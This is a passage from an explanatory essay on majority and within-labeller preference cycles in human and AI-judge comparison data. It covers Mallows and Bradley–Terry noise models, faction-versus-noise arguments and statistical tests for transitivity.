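If two rankings come from the same Mallows model and each puts a given pair in the central order with probability $q$, that pair contributes $(2q-1)^2$ to the expected τ. Four designs form three pairs of neighbours, two pairs that are two places apart and one pair that is three places apart. At φ = 0.57, the values of $q$ are 64%, 72% and 79%, and the expected τ is

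$$\frac{3 \times 0.075 + 2 \times 0.192 + 0.337}{6} \approx 0.158.$$

This is very close to the observed 0.159, so φ = 0.57 reproduces the designers' agreement. Nothing in the fit uses the cycles.

The same φ also predicts how often majority cycles occur. For five designers with one ranking each, the predicted rate is 3.8% for each of the triads made up of the top three or bottom three designs, and 2.1% for each of the other two, which leave out one of the middle designs. The four rates add up to an expected 0.119 cyclic triads per prompt. Four designs can contain at most two cyclic triads, so the predicted share of prompts with at least one is between 6% and 12%. The observed share was 15.0%, which is lower than random rankings would produce but slightly higher than predicted by a Mallows model with the right amount of agreement.

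This version assumes that φ is the same for every prompt, but designers might agree more on some prompts than on others. In the extreme case, they are unanimous on 15.9% of prompts and rank the designs at random on the remaining 84.1%. The mean τ is still 0.159, but the expected cycle rate is 0.841 × 21.1%, or 17.7%. The observed rate of 15.0% is again slightly lower than expected.

The table applies both calculations to all nine criteria and the three older datasets:

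| Criterion or dataset | Mean τ | Observed cycles | Expected, same φ for every prompt | Expected, unanimous or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall | 0.159 | 15.0% | 6–12% | 17.7% |
| Aesthetics: mood | 0.147 | 12.5% | 6–13% | 18.0% |
| Aesthetics: hierarchy | 0.128 | 8.7% | 7–14% | 18.4% |
| Aesthetics: colour | 0.103 | 13.8% | 8–16% | 18.9% |
| Aesthetics: typography | 0.119 | 7.5% | 7–15% | 18.6% |
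| Description: overall | 0.163 | 15.0% | 6–12% | 17.7% |
| Description: colour | 0.144 | 11.3% | 6–13% | 18.1% |
| Description: layout | 0.182 | 15.0% | 5–10% | 17.3% |
| Description: typography | 0.224 | 6.2% | 4–8% | 16.4% |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 10.7% | 6–13% | 18.1% |
| MovieLens | 0.216 | 14.6% | 4–8% | 16.5% |
| HPSv2, best four generators | 0.302 | 6.0% | 2–5% | 14.7% |

Six of the nine design criteria fall inside the range for a constant φ, and three lie above it. Those three are weak evidence of anything unusual because each criterion has only 80 prompts, and 12 cycles in 80 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 24%. The total across all criteria is a steadier comparison. The designers produced cycles on 84 prompts, while a constant φ for each criterion predicts between 45 and 90, the unanimous-or-random version predicts 129, and random rankings predict 152.

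The choice between the first two versions doesn't have to be arbitrary, because they predict different voting patterns. Zhu and colleagues report how often the five designers split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on a pair:

| Split | Observed | Same φ for every prompt | Unanimous or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 45% | 53% |

The calculated columns use the average τ over all nine criteria, 0.152, which corresponds to φ ≈ 0.58. A constant φ comes much closer to the real votes. The small differences, fewer 4–1 splits and more 3–2 splits, are in the direction that mild variation between prompts would produce. Some variation is plausible because four generators will produce similar logos for one prompt and one obvious failure for another. This variation would also push the expected number of cycles towards the upper end of the range or slightly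 beyond, where the observed total lies. Random error around one ranking per prompt can therefore account for roughly the number of majority cycles in the design data.

The film ratings are harder to explain this way. Their cycle rate of 14.6% is well above the 4–8% that a constant φ allows, and it comes from 24,000 draws, although these reuse the same people and films many times. A random set of four films may include a clear favourite or four near-equals, so agreement probably varies more between sets of films than between design prompts. Ratings from one to five also leave many ties, and breaking them arbitrarily adds noise. A developer who compared the film data only with the random-ranking rate of 21.1% would see fewer cycles than expected and miss that there are more than a constant φ allows.

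### Cycles in the answers of AI judges

Cycle rates are much easier to find for AI judges, which can compare every pair for a few cents and don't get bored. Developers increasingly use such judges to supply the preferences that people used to give. The published rates vary widely, partly because they count different things:

| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Voting with the Graph* | Several, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompts with four responses | 5–9% |
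| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Triads | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | Triads | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | Triads | 15.3% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Several | Documents with eight summaries | 33–50% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* | Several | Triads with the same winners in both orders | At most 1.7% |

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each judge four responses to a prompt and asked it to compare all six pairs. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. A low error rate is enough to produce these results. If the four responses have a true order, a single error creates a cycle only when it reverses two responses that are not neighbours, which is true of three of the six pairs. The share of prompts with a cycle is therefore about three times the error rate. Independent errors on 2% of comparisons would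 produce cycles on 5.8% of prompts, and errors on 3% would produce them on 8.6%. The real error rate could be a little higher, because the judges called about 8% of pairs ties, and a tie can break a cycle.

An error rate of 3% corresponds to a cycle rate of 2.9% per triad. The 4.7% that Jahan and colleagues found for GPT-4o therefore reflects more inconsistency than the 5.0% for GPT-5.2, even though it is slightly lower. Jahan and colleagues do not report how many triads they tested, so the margin of error on their three rates is unknown.

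A judge can produce few cycles and still make many errors. With one set of instructions, the judge Qwen3-32B picked the correct response in 85.7% of the comparisons with a known answer and produced cycles on 6.7% of prompts. If its errors on the other 14.3% were independent, about 34% of prompts would contain a cycle. Even if the errors were concentrated in difficult prompts, the rate would probably be higher than 6.7%. For example, a judge that tossed a coin for every pair on 29% of prompts and made no errors elsewhere would have about the same error rate, but would produce cycles on 18% of prompts. Many of Qwen3-32B's errors must therefore form wrong rankings that contain no cycles, as they would if it reliably preferred a confident answer to a correct one.

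More cautious instructions reduced the same judge's cycle rate from 6.7% to 2.3%, but also its accuracy to 76.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, since a judge that often declines to choose leaves fewer complete triads. How researchers treat ties when counting cycles can matter just as much. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for a small Llama-3 model, but its definition covers every case where the judge prefers A to B and B to C and does not prefer A to C. If the judge can declare ties, a tie between A and C also counts as a violation. Amidei calculates that only 13 of the 27 possible patterns are consistent when ties are allowed, so random answers would be inconsistent 52% of the time, compared with 25% without ties.

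AI judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, which is another source of inconsistency that the independent-error model does not include. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested 800 triads of news summaries, presenting every pair in both orders, and kept only the triads where the judge chose the same winner of each pair in both orders. At most 1.7% of the remaining triads were cyclic, and four of the eight combinations tested had no cycles. Position may therefore have caused many of the cycles that other studies counted. But the filter also removes the most closely matched summaries, where a judge without position bias would make the most errors, so the drop does not measure the effect of position alone.

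Cycles also cluster in particular texts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes a test with eight summaries of each of 30 documents, or 56 triads per document. Depending on the judge, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 17 of one judge's 56 triads for a document (30.4%) were cyclic. Random choices would produce 14 on average, so the judge did no better than guessing on that document.

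Random noise could produce such an uneven distribution if the error rate varies between documents, although the paper argues that it could not. A single error rate for all documents would be unlikely to produce it. But the documents with many cycles were typically those whose summaries differed only subtly in quality, where random errors should be most common. A judge that orders most sets of summaries easily and guesses when they are nearly equal would show the same pattern.

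## Can a cycle rate tell noise from disagreement?

A cycle rate can tell noise from disagreement only in extreme cases. When three different people judge the three pairs of a triad, random error around a shared ranking can make at most 25% of triads cyclic, and a mixture of people who each have their own ranking can make at most 33.3% cyclic. Below 25%, disagreement can produce the same rates as noise. A developer learns more by comparing these triads with triads in which one person judged all three pairs.

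### A formula for three independent judgements

The between-labeller rates calculated so far are all special cases of one formula. Number the responses 1, 2 and 3, and let $p_{12}$ be the probability that a randomly chosen labeller picks 1 over 2, and so on. The algebra is simpler with leads than with probabilities:

$$x = 2p_{12}-1, \qquad y = 2p_{23}-1, \qquad z = 2p_{13}-1.$$

A lead is the share of labellers who pick one response minus the share who pick the other. If 70% pick response 1 over response 2, the lead is $x = 0.4$, and an even split gives a lead of zero.

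One loop has probability $p_{12}\,p_{23}\,(1-p_{13})$ and the opposite loop has probability $(1-p_{12})(1-p_{23})\,p_{13}$. Adding them and substituting the leads gives

$$\frac{(1+x)(1+y)(1-z) + (1-x)(1-y)(1+z)}{8} = \frac{1+xy-xz-yz}{4}.$$

The terms with one lead or all three cancel, so leads remain only in products of two. If all three leads equal $2p-1$, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)$, the rate for independent errors.

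### The most that noise can produce

To find the highest cycle rate that noise can produce, we number the responses so that 1 usually beats 2 and 2 usually beats 3. Then $x$ and $y$ are not negative. Strong stochastic transitivity requires $z$ to be at least as large as both, so $xz$ is at least as large as $xy$, and $yz$ is not negative. Therefore $xy - xz - yz$ cannot be positive, and the cycle rate cannot exceed 25%.

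This ceiling applies to independent errors, to a fresh Mallows ranking for every comparison and to Bradley–Terry noise. It also applies to Thurstone's model, an older relative of Bradley–Terry, because both satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes. The proof still works under the moderate condition, where $z$ only has to be at least the smaller of $x$ and $y$. The weak condition is not enough, because if everyone picks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 but tosses a coin between 1 and 3, half of all triads are cyclic.

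A cycle rate below 25% does not show that the strong condition holds. Suppose again that A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time, which breaks the condition. The cycle rate is 18.5%, well within the range of ordinary noise. It would exceed 25% only if A beat C less than 62% of the time.

### The most that rankings can produce

Now let each labeller hold any ranking. A loop has three steps: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of labellers who agree with each step. Every ranking agrees with one or two of the steps, so $a+b+c$ lies between 1 and 2.

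Psychologists call this restriction the triangle inequality and usually write its upper bound as $P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC} \le 1$. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses it to check whether a person's inconsistent choices could come from switching between rankings. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* describes the same condition for people, animals and language models.

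If three different people judge the pairs, the cycle rate is $abc + (1-a)(1-b)(1-c)$. For a fixed sum $S = a+b+c$, a product of three such numbers is largest when they are equal, so the rate is at most

$$\left(\frac{S}{3}\right)^3 + \left(1-\frac{S}{3}\right)^3.$$

For $S$ between 1 and 2, this expression is largest at the endpoints, where it equals $8/27 + 1/27$, or 33.3%. Three equal factions in Condorcet's pattern reach this maximum, because two-thirds of labellers support each step of the loop. Random errors cannot raise the rate above it, because they move each share towards one half and keep the sum between 1 and 2.

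Two factions of labellers cannot produce a between-labeller cycle rate above 25%. If a share $q$ of labellers have one ranking and the rest have another, the rate is $q(1-q)$ when the rankings differ on two or three pairs, and zero when they differ on one. Adding errors does not lift it above 25%. A rate between 25% and 33.3% therefore requires at least three different rankings, or labellers who do not use rankings, but it does not require a majority cycle. For example, if 60% of labellers have the ranking A, B, C, 20% have B, C, A and 20% have C, A, B, the rate is 28%, but the majority agrees with the largest faction on every pair.

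Only a cycle rate above 33.3% shows that some answers do not come from rankings. The labeller in the vaccine example, who chose the easier text unless the other was far more thorough, could produce such a rate. If everyone used that rule and made errors on 10% of comparisons, 73% of triads like the one in that example would be cyclic. But a dataset's cycle rate is an average over many prompts. If one prompt in ten had the 73% rate and the rest had a rate of 5%, the average would be only about 12%.

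Both ceilings assume that each pair's judge is chosen at random. Suppose one faction ranks the responses A, B, C and judges A–B and B–C, while a faction with the opposite ranking judges A–C. Every triad is then cyclic, although nobody has made an error. A very small pool of labellers also breaks the assumption. If the three people in Condorcet's example each receive one pair at random, half of the possible assignments produce a cycle. A developer who finds a very high cycle rate should first check which labellers judged which pairs.

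### Factions that look like noise

As in the earlier example of an 84–16 split, two error-free factions with opposite rankings can produce the same cycle rate as one group that makes errors. If 70% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A, the between-labeller rate is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The rate is the same if everyone ranks them A, B, C but gets 30% of comparisons wrong. In both populations, each answer follows the ranking A, B, C with probability 70%, independently of the other two, so each of the eight possible patterns of answers is as common in one population as in the other. No statistic from these triads can therefore distinguish the two populations unless the developer can link answers from the same person.

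Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result for single pairs. They consider anonymous answers where each labeller must pick one of two responses, and distinguish three possible sources of a split vote:

- People hold stable preferences that differ.
- People waver between the two responses.
- People have no preference and toss a coin because the interface demands an answer.

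Anonymous answers show the overall lead but not whether it came from noise, lasting disagreement, or both. A 70–30 vote could come from two fixed camps, from people who each pick A with probability 70%, or from a mix in which 40% always pick A and 60% choose at random. On a scale where 0 means no lasting disagreement and 1 means two equal camps whose members never change their answers, a 70–30 vote is compatible with any value from 0 to 0.84.

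Collecting more anonymous answers does not help. Saravanan and colleagues show that any test for telling two such populations apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. This matters because the populations call for different responses from a developer, such as averaging out the errors, personalising the chatbot or letting labellers say that they have no preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a related limit, which is that no method can learn users' average reward from anonymous preferences when users differ.

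The ambiguity remains at the 33.3% ceiling. Three equal factions whose members' rankings follow Condorcet's pattern give each step of the loop two-thirds support. A single group whose members have no ranking, but all share the cyclic preference and get a third of comparisons wrong, gives each step the same support. Either group could have produced the answers.

Some disagreement does not affect the cycle rate. Suppose half the labellers rank the responses A, B, C and the other half B, A, C. The two halves disagree about which response is best, but everyone puts C last, so no cycle can form without errors. If the labellers make errors on 10% of comparisons, the cycle rate is 9%, the same as if they all shared one ranking. This holds for any other split between these two rankings.

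### Opposite rankings cancel in a majority vote

Majority cycles are even less sensitive to opposed factions. If 70% of labellers hold the ranking A, B, C and 30% hold C, B, A, the larger faction wins every vote and the result is A, B, C. In a panel of three or five drawn from this population, the smaller faction may be in the majority, but then it wins every vote instead. An odd-sized panel from two error-free factions never produces a majority cycle, whatever their rankings are.

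List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, gives a condition for majority cycles, due to Nicholas Miller, that explains why two opposed factions don't produce one. The six rankings of three options form three pairs of exact opposites, and votes for a ranking cancel votes for its opposite. After cancelling, at most three rankings have votes left. A majority cycle occurs only if three rankings remain, they fit Condorcet's pattern, and none has half or more of the remaining votes. Two opposed factions leave only the larger faction's ranking, which then wins.

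Few populations meet this condition. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) cite an exact figure of 1/16 of all mixtures of the six rankings, which is consistent with the simulation by Liu and colleagues. In almost all of the other 15/16, which include very deeply divided populations, majority cycles disappear as the number of labellers grows.

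Tsetlin and colleagues prove that for three options and a very large number of voters, uniformly random rankings produce more majority cycles than any other population that doesn't itself contain a majority cycle. A rate below the random-ranking rate is therefore weak evidence for or against factions, because a population with factions will usually be below it too. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) extends part of this result to any number of options and to voters who each have their own distribution of rankings. If no mixture of those distributions contains a cycle, even one that involves ties, the probability of a majority cycle falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

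The theorem about random rankings does not hold for small panels. Suppose just over half of a population ranks the options A > B > C, and the rest split evenly between B > C > A and C > A > B. The population has a clear majority ranking, but a random panel of five produces a majority cycle about 29% of the time, compared with 6.9% for random rankings. So a high cycle rate among five labellers does not prove that the wider population has cyclic preferences.

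### Strong disagreement without cycles

People can disagree sharply without creating majority cycles when their preferences are single-peaked. Options often lie along a line, such as from short to long or from cautious to blunt. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

Take a short, a medium and a long response to the same prompt. Someone with single-peaked preferences about length can rank any of them first, but never puts the medium response last. This leaves four of the six rankings:

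- short, medium, long
- medium, short, long
- medium, long, short
- long, medium, short

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles, as the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) explains. This is easy to prove for three responses. If the medium response beats both others, it is the clear winner and there is no cycle. If it loses to the short response, a majority of labellers must rank short first, medium second and long last, because that is the only one of the four single-peaked rankings that puts short above medium. The majority vote on every pair then follows that ranking, so there is no cycle. The same argument applies if the medium response loses to the long one.

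Two people with single-peaked preferences can rank responses in exactly opposite orders, because one may want the shortest response and the other the longest. *Sign representation of single-peaked preferences and Bruhat orders* (2022) lists eight of the 24 possible rankings of four options as single-peaked, including 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse.

Suppose 40% of labellers prefer the short response, 30% the medium one and 30% the long one, and those who prefer the medium one are evenly divided on the other two. Their majority votes contain no cycle. But if a different person judges each pair, the between-labeller cycle rate is 22.5%, the same as for people who share a ranking and make errors on 34% of comparisons. No mixture of single-peaked rankings can take this rate above 25%, which is also the ceiling for noise, so a developer cannot detect this kind of disagreement by checking whether the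 rate exceeds that ceiling.

Other patterns of disagreement also avoid majority cycles. Elkind and colleagues describe single-crossing preferences, where the voters rather than the options form a spectrum. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2026) studies the whole class of such patterns. A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle when an odd number of voters each choose a ranking from it.

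Cycles can become less likely even if only some voters have single-peaked preferences. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, report a 1969 simulation by Richard Niemi in which the chance of a group ranking without cycles rose with the share of single-peaked voters. Cycles are harder to rule out when responses differ on several independent qualities, since Elkind and colleagues note that single-peaked preferences in more than one dimension can produce them. They also cite studies suggesting that majority cycles are rare in real elections, even though few people would attribute the disagreement between voters to carelessly marked ballots.

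### Do few majority cycles rule out factions?

Zhu and colleagues drew this conclusion about the graphic designers in *TASTE*. The same low average agreement can arise because people share a weak common ranking or because they belong to factions with different tastes, so they added majority cycles as a separate test. They expected a weak common ranking to produce fewer cycles than random rankings would, and factions to produce more. Because no criterion had more cycles than random rankings, they recommended a single reward model over one that combines several specialised models.

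The test can detect factions in Condorcet's pattern. Five designers drawn at random from three equal factions of this kind produce a majority cycle among three designs 37% of the time, compared with 6.9% for random rankings. If the five were split two, two and one on every prompt, they would produce a cycle every time. Given the observed rates, such factions are very unlikely to be a regular feature of the data.

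But Zhu and colleagues define factions more broadly, as groups whose preferences are consistent within each group and unrelated between groups. Suppose three designers share one ranking of the four designs, and the other two share a ranking that agrees with it on three of the six pairs, so the two rankings are unrelated in this sense. The five designers produce no majority cycles, and their average Kendall's τ is 0.4. By the paper's reasoning, these results would be evidence of a common ranking.

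The observed figures do not exclude factions of this kind either. The following invented population reproduces the average rate of majority cycles and the average voting splits across all nine criteria:

| Share of prompts | The five designers' rankings | Prompts with a majority cycle | Pairs split 5–0 | Pairs split 4–1 | Pairs split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.4% | All random | 21.1% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 62.5% |
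| 24.0% | Three share one ranking, two share an unrelated one | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 18.8% | Four share one ranking, one holds its opposite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.8% | All the same | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All prompts | Invented population | 11.7% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| All prompts | Observed designers | 11.7% | 17% | 36% | 47% |

The average τ also matches, because the voting splits determine it. The designers in this population form factions on 43% of prompts. There is no reason to think real designers behave this way, and a Mallows model with one φ per criterion explains the same data far more simply. But that is an argument from simplicity, and the low cycle rate adds little to it. The full distribution of agreement across prompts might distinguish the two explanations.

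In the study by Zhu and colleagues, one designer in the aesthetics group was part of the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria, and one in the description group was on three of four. Zhu and colleagues regard both as low-agreement raters and suggest giving the designers' answers less weight or collecting a second round of labels. Either designer could be careless, or could have a consistent taste that the other four do not share. If the disagreement reflects taste, giving the designer's answers less weight would weaken a minority view rather than reduce noise.

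### One person or three?

Within-labeller triads can distinguish the two populations that both produced 21% between-labeller cycles. The within-labeller rate is zero for the error-free factions but still 21% for the noisy group. A small sample is enough to see the difference. If the true rate were 21%, the probability of finding no cycles in 20 independent triads would be less than 1%.

| Population | Three people, one pair each | One person, all three pairs | Majority votes of a very large group |
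|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ranking, 30% errors | 21% | 21% | almost none |
| Two opposite factions, 70 to 30, no errors | 21% | 0% | almost none |
| A Mallows ranking for each person, φ ≈ 0.58, no errors | 21% | 0% | almost none |
| Three equal factions in Condorcet's pattern, no errors | 33.3% | 0% | almost all |
| One shared cyclic preference, errors on a third of comparisons | 33.3% | 33.3% | almost all |

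Real labellers probably combine error with disagreement. Suppose each person has a ranking and misreports each pair with probability θ. The within-labeller rate is $W = \theta(1-\theta)$, whatever the rankings are. Errors shrink every lead by a factor of $1-2\theta$, which changes the between-labeller rate $B$ in a predictable way. A developer can therefore solve for $R$, the between-labeller rate that the rankings would produce without errors:

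$$R = \frac{B-W}{1-4W}.$$

Suppose 80% of labellers hold one ranking, 20% hold its opposite, and everyone misreports one pair in six. Then $B$ is 21% and $W$ is 13.9%, so the formula gives $R$ = 16%. This is the correct rate for the two factions, 0.8 × 0.2.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate. In the earlier example, all the labellers shared one ranking, but half were right 95% of the time and half 60%. Their cycle rates were 14.4% within labellers and 17.4% between them, which would give $R$ = 7.2% even though nobody disagreed. Labellers who remember their previous answers and try to be consistent also lower $W$, which makes disagreement look larger than it is. But $R$ is zero when factions disagree only about two neighbouring responses, because this never creates cycles.

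A high within-labeller cycle rate does not always come from random error. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that reports the same contradictory comparisons every time, as the labeller in the vaccine example would. A labeller may also switch between rankings from question to question, perhaps judging accuracy in one comparison and tone in another. That labeller's triads then have the same cycle rate as triads judged by members of different factions.

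AI judges may switch in this way. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. In nearly all cases, noise around a single ordering could not explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better, but the number of orderings varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, one was enough to predict Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required almost five. A developer who treats such a model as one labeller with a single ordering would mistake cycles produced by a mixture of consistent orderings for noise.

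Even a within-labeller cycle rate of zero does not show whether labellers form two opposed factions or have rankings scattered around a common one. The table has the same rates for both cases, so both fit a dataset with 21% cycles between labellers and none within them. The rates also do not show whether people would give the same rankings next week. If they would not, much of what looks like disagreement is random variation.

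## Which tests and data do better?

A cycle rate reduces a set of comparisons to one number. Psychologists and statisticians have developed tests that use more of the information. Depending on the test, a developer can rule out coin-tossing, random error around a single ranking, or any mixture of people who each have a ranking. Most tests need several judgements of the same pair, so the developer has to choose the test before collecting the data.

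### Loops and reversals

Kendall and Babington Smith's 1940 test compares the number of cyclic triads in a labeller's choices with the number expected from coin-tossing. If a labeller compares all 15 pairs of six responses, there are 20 triads, and coin-tossing would make five of them cyclic on average. At the usual 5% level, only a labeller with no cyclic triads does significantly better than chance, and someone who is right 90% of the time manages this in just 37% of cases. Longer lists make the test more reliable, but passing it shows only that the labeller isn't choosing at random. It doesn't show whether the remaining cycles come from slips or from something else.

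In 1961 the statistician Patrick Slater proposed counting the smallest number of choices that someone would have to reverse to leave a consistent ranking. In a single triad this matches the count of cyclic triads, but in longer lists the two can differ greatly. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who ranks the numbers from 0 to 101 and always prefers the larger one, with a single exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, there is one cyclic triad, but if it is preferring 0 to 101, there are 100. Slater's count is 1 in both cases, so it is closer to the number of slips, but judging whether it is high or low still requires a null model.

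The count of cyclic triads also misses loops. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 items with ten comparisons of every pair and built two overlapping loops into the preferences. Two loops hardly change a count over 4,060 triads, so the 1940 test, applied to the majority result for each pair, detected them in only 7.8% of simulations (its power). That is barely above the 5% rate of false alarms it would raise without any loops.

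Singh and Davidov's own test had a power of 81.8%. It fits a score to each item, compares each pair's average result with the difference between the two items' scores, and adds up the squared gaps. It needs graded comparisons, in which a labeller reports how much better one response is. A version of the old count that also used the grades had a power of 49.6%, so more than half of the improvement came from the grades and the rest from using all the pairs together.

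The test works because any set of graded preferences splits into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part (Singh and Davidov, 2024, *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*). Suppose labellers on average rate A two points better than B and B two points better than C, but A only one point better than C. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 account for leads of 1, 1 and 2. The remainder is a loop, with one point for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. With enough data the test would detect this loop, even though the labellers still rank A above B and B above C.

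A rejection rules out scores whose differences add up, but the labellers may still share a ranking. This matters for choices without grades, where Singh and Davidov replace the score differences with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Honest labellers with a fixed error rate would fail that version of the test, because they are no more accurate on distant pairs than on close ones. Singh and Davidov do not consider it fully satisfactory and leave better tests for such choices as an open problem.

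Their theory also shows why ordinary reward-model data are hard to test. If each pair is compared only once, their method needs outside information about either the size of the noise or which items might form loops. Repeated judgements of the same pair can show how large the noise is.

Even a clear rejection may not show which items are responsible. The test rejected additive scores in all nine NBA seasons that Singh and Davidov analysed. But a team they linked to loops in one season had only a 51% chance of being linked to loops in the next, compared with 39% for other teams.

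### Conditions on the rates

If labellers judge the same pair many times, a developer can estimate how often A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, and check whether the three rates are compatible with a given explanation. To see how demanding each condition is, imagine drawing the three rates at random, each from 0 to 100%:

| Condition | What broken conditions rule out | Share of random rates that meet it |
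|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | One score per response with Bradley–Terry noise | 0% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | One shared ranking with independent errors, Mallows noise or Bradley–Terry noise | 25% |
| Triangle inequality | Any mixture of rankings | 66.7% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | One shared ranking that people follow more often than not on every pair | 75% |

Under Bradley–Terry, any two of the three rates determine the third, so random rates almost never fit the model. Weak stochastic transitivity fails only when the three majorities form a loop, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations of winners. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the top item's lead over the bottom one to be the largest of the three leads, which happens in a third of the cases without a loop.

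Data can easily violate a strict condition, but a violation rules out relatively little. Rates that satisfy the strong condition always satisfy the triangle inequality too. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that neither the triangle inequality nor the weak condition implies the other.

### Testing for one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested whether language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Seven models each compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, and sampled each model's answers repeatedly.

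They then sorted the items by average win rate and examined every set of three. If the top item ought to beat the bottom one at least 80% of the time but wins only 75%, the deficit is five percentage points. If it wins 80% or more, the deficit is zero. Their statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 sets.

Observed rates fluctuate, so the average deficit will be above zero even if one noisy ranking explains the data. To estimate how large a deficit to expect in that case, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. They required only that the curve give 50% for a gap of zero and never fall as the gap grew. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve, with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data, and counted how many had an average deficit at least as large as the real one.

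For most combinations of model and task, the real deficit was so large that the p-value was 0.001, the lowest value reported. Changes in wording or position cannot explain this, because the deficit was also larger than expected within each combination of prompt and presentation order. In one example, the models had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete.

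The violations varied greatly in size. On the moral dilemmas, OLMo 3 7B's average deficit was typically about 9 percentage points higher than noise would produce, while the excess for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations was 0.02 points. Both were statistically significant, because with this many comparisons a test can detect a departure far too small to matter. A developer who uses this method should report the excess along with the p-value.

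The very small excesses also depend on an approximation. The null model uses the gap between two items' average win rates in place of the gap between their underlying scores. Chawla and colleagues justify this for scores that are close together. When scores are widely spread, the best few items all win nearly every comparison, so large differences in their scores become small differences in average win rate, and the simulated datasets may contain the wrong amount of noise. This could plausibly produce an excess of 0.02 points, but an excess of 9 points is much harder to explain this way. The paper's conclusion that no single ordering with any independent noise can explain the choices is therefore better supported for models with large excesses than for those with very small ones.

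A rejection also does not show that a model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B violated the condition even on city populations, which have a correct order. Many of the violations involved particular cities. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, came third in two of the orderings that the researchers inferred from the model's choices and 41st in the main one. Sets of three cities that included Denver broke the condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. Labellers could make the same kind of error if, for example, some believe a false claim in one of the responses.

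### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Data that break strong stochastic transitivity may still come from people who each have a ranking, or from one person who switches between rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an academic who always chooses the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day. She has a clear ranking on any given day, but across days she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

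A second academic picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices form a ranking, but no mixture of rankings can produce her rates. In such a mixture, at most 10% of the rankings could put B above A and at most 10% could put C above B, so at least 80% would put A above C. This limit follows from the triangle inequality, which requires the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A to add up to between 1 and 2.

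The first academic's rates add up to exactly 2 and the second's to 2.1. If the three answers are independent, 33.3% of the first academic's triads are cyclic but only 25% of the second's, so cycle rates would rank the two academics in the wrong order.

For up to five options, any rates that satisfy every triangle inequality can come from some mixture of rankings. With more options, rates from a mixture must still satisfy the inequalities, but satisfying them no longer guarantees that a mixture exists. The test is much sharper with five options than with three. Two-thirds of random rates for three options pass, but when Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of rates outside the permitted region for five options and simulated 20 choices per pair from each, none of the simulated datasets fell inside that region.

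The best-known claim that people have cyclic preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. He expected some of them to ignore small differences in the chance of winning but not large ones, as the labeller in the vaccine example did with thoroughness. He selected eight people from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, and each judged each of the ten possible pairs of five gambles 20 times. Tversky concluded that some of them violated weak stochastic transitivity.

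Later analyses weakened this evidence. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the violations was statistically significant under a correct test. Regenwetter and colleagues then pointed out that even a real violation of the weak condition could come from a person who switches between rankings. When they applied the triangle inequality to the same data, six of the eight people had rates outside the permitted region, but only one person's departure was too large to attribute to chance.

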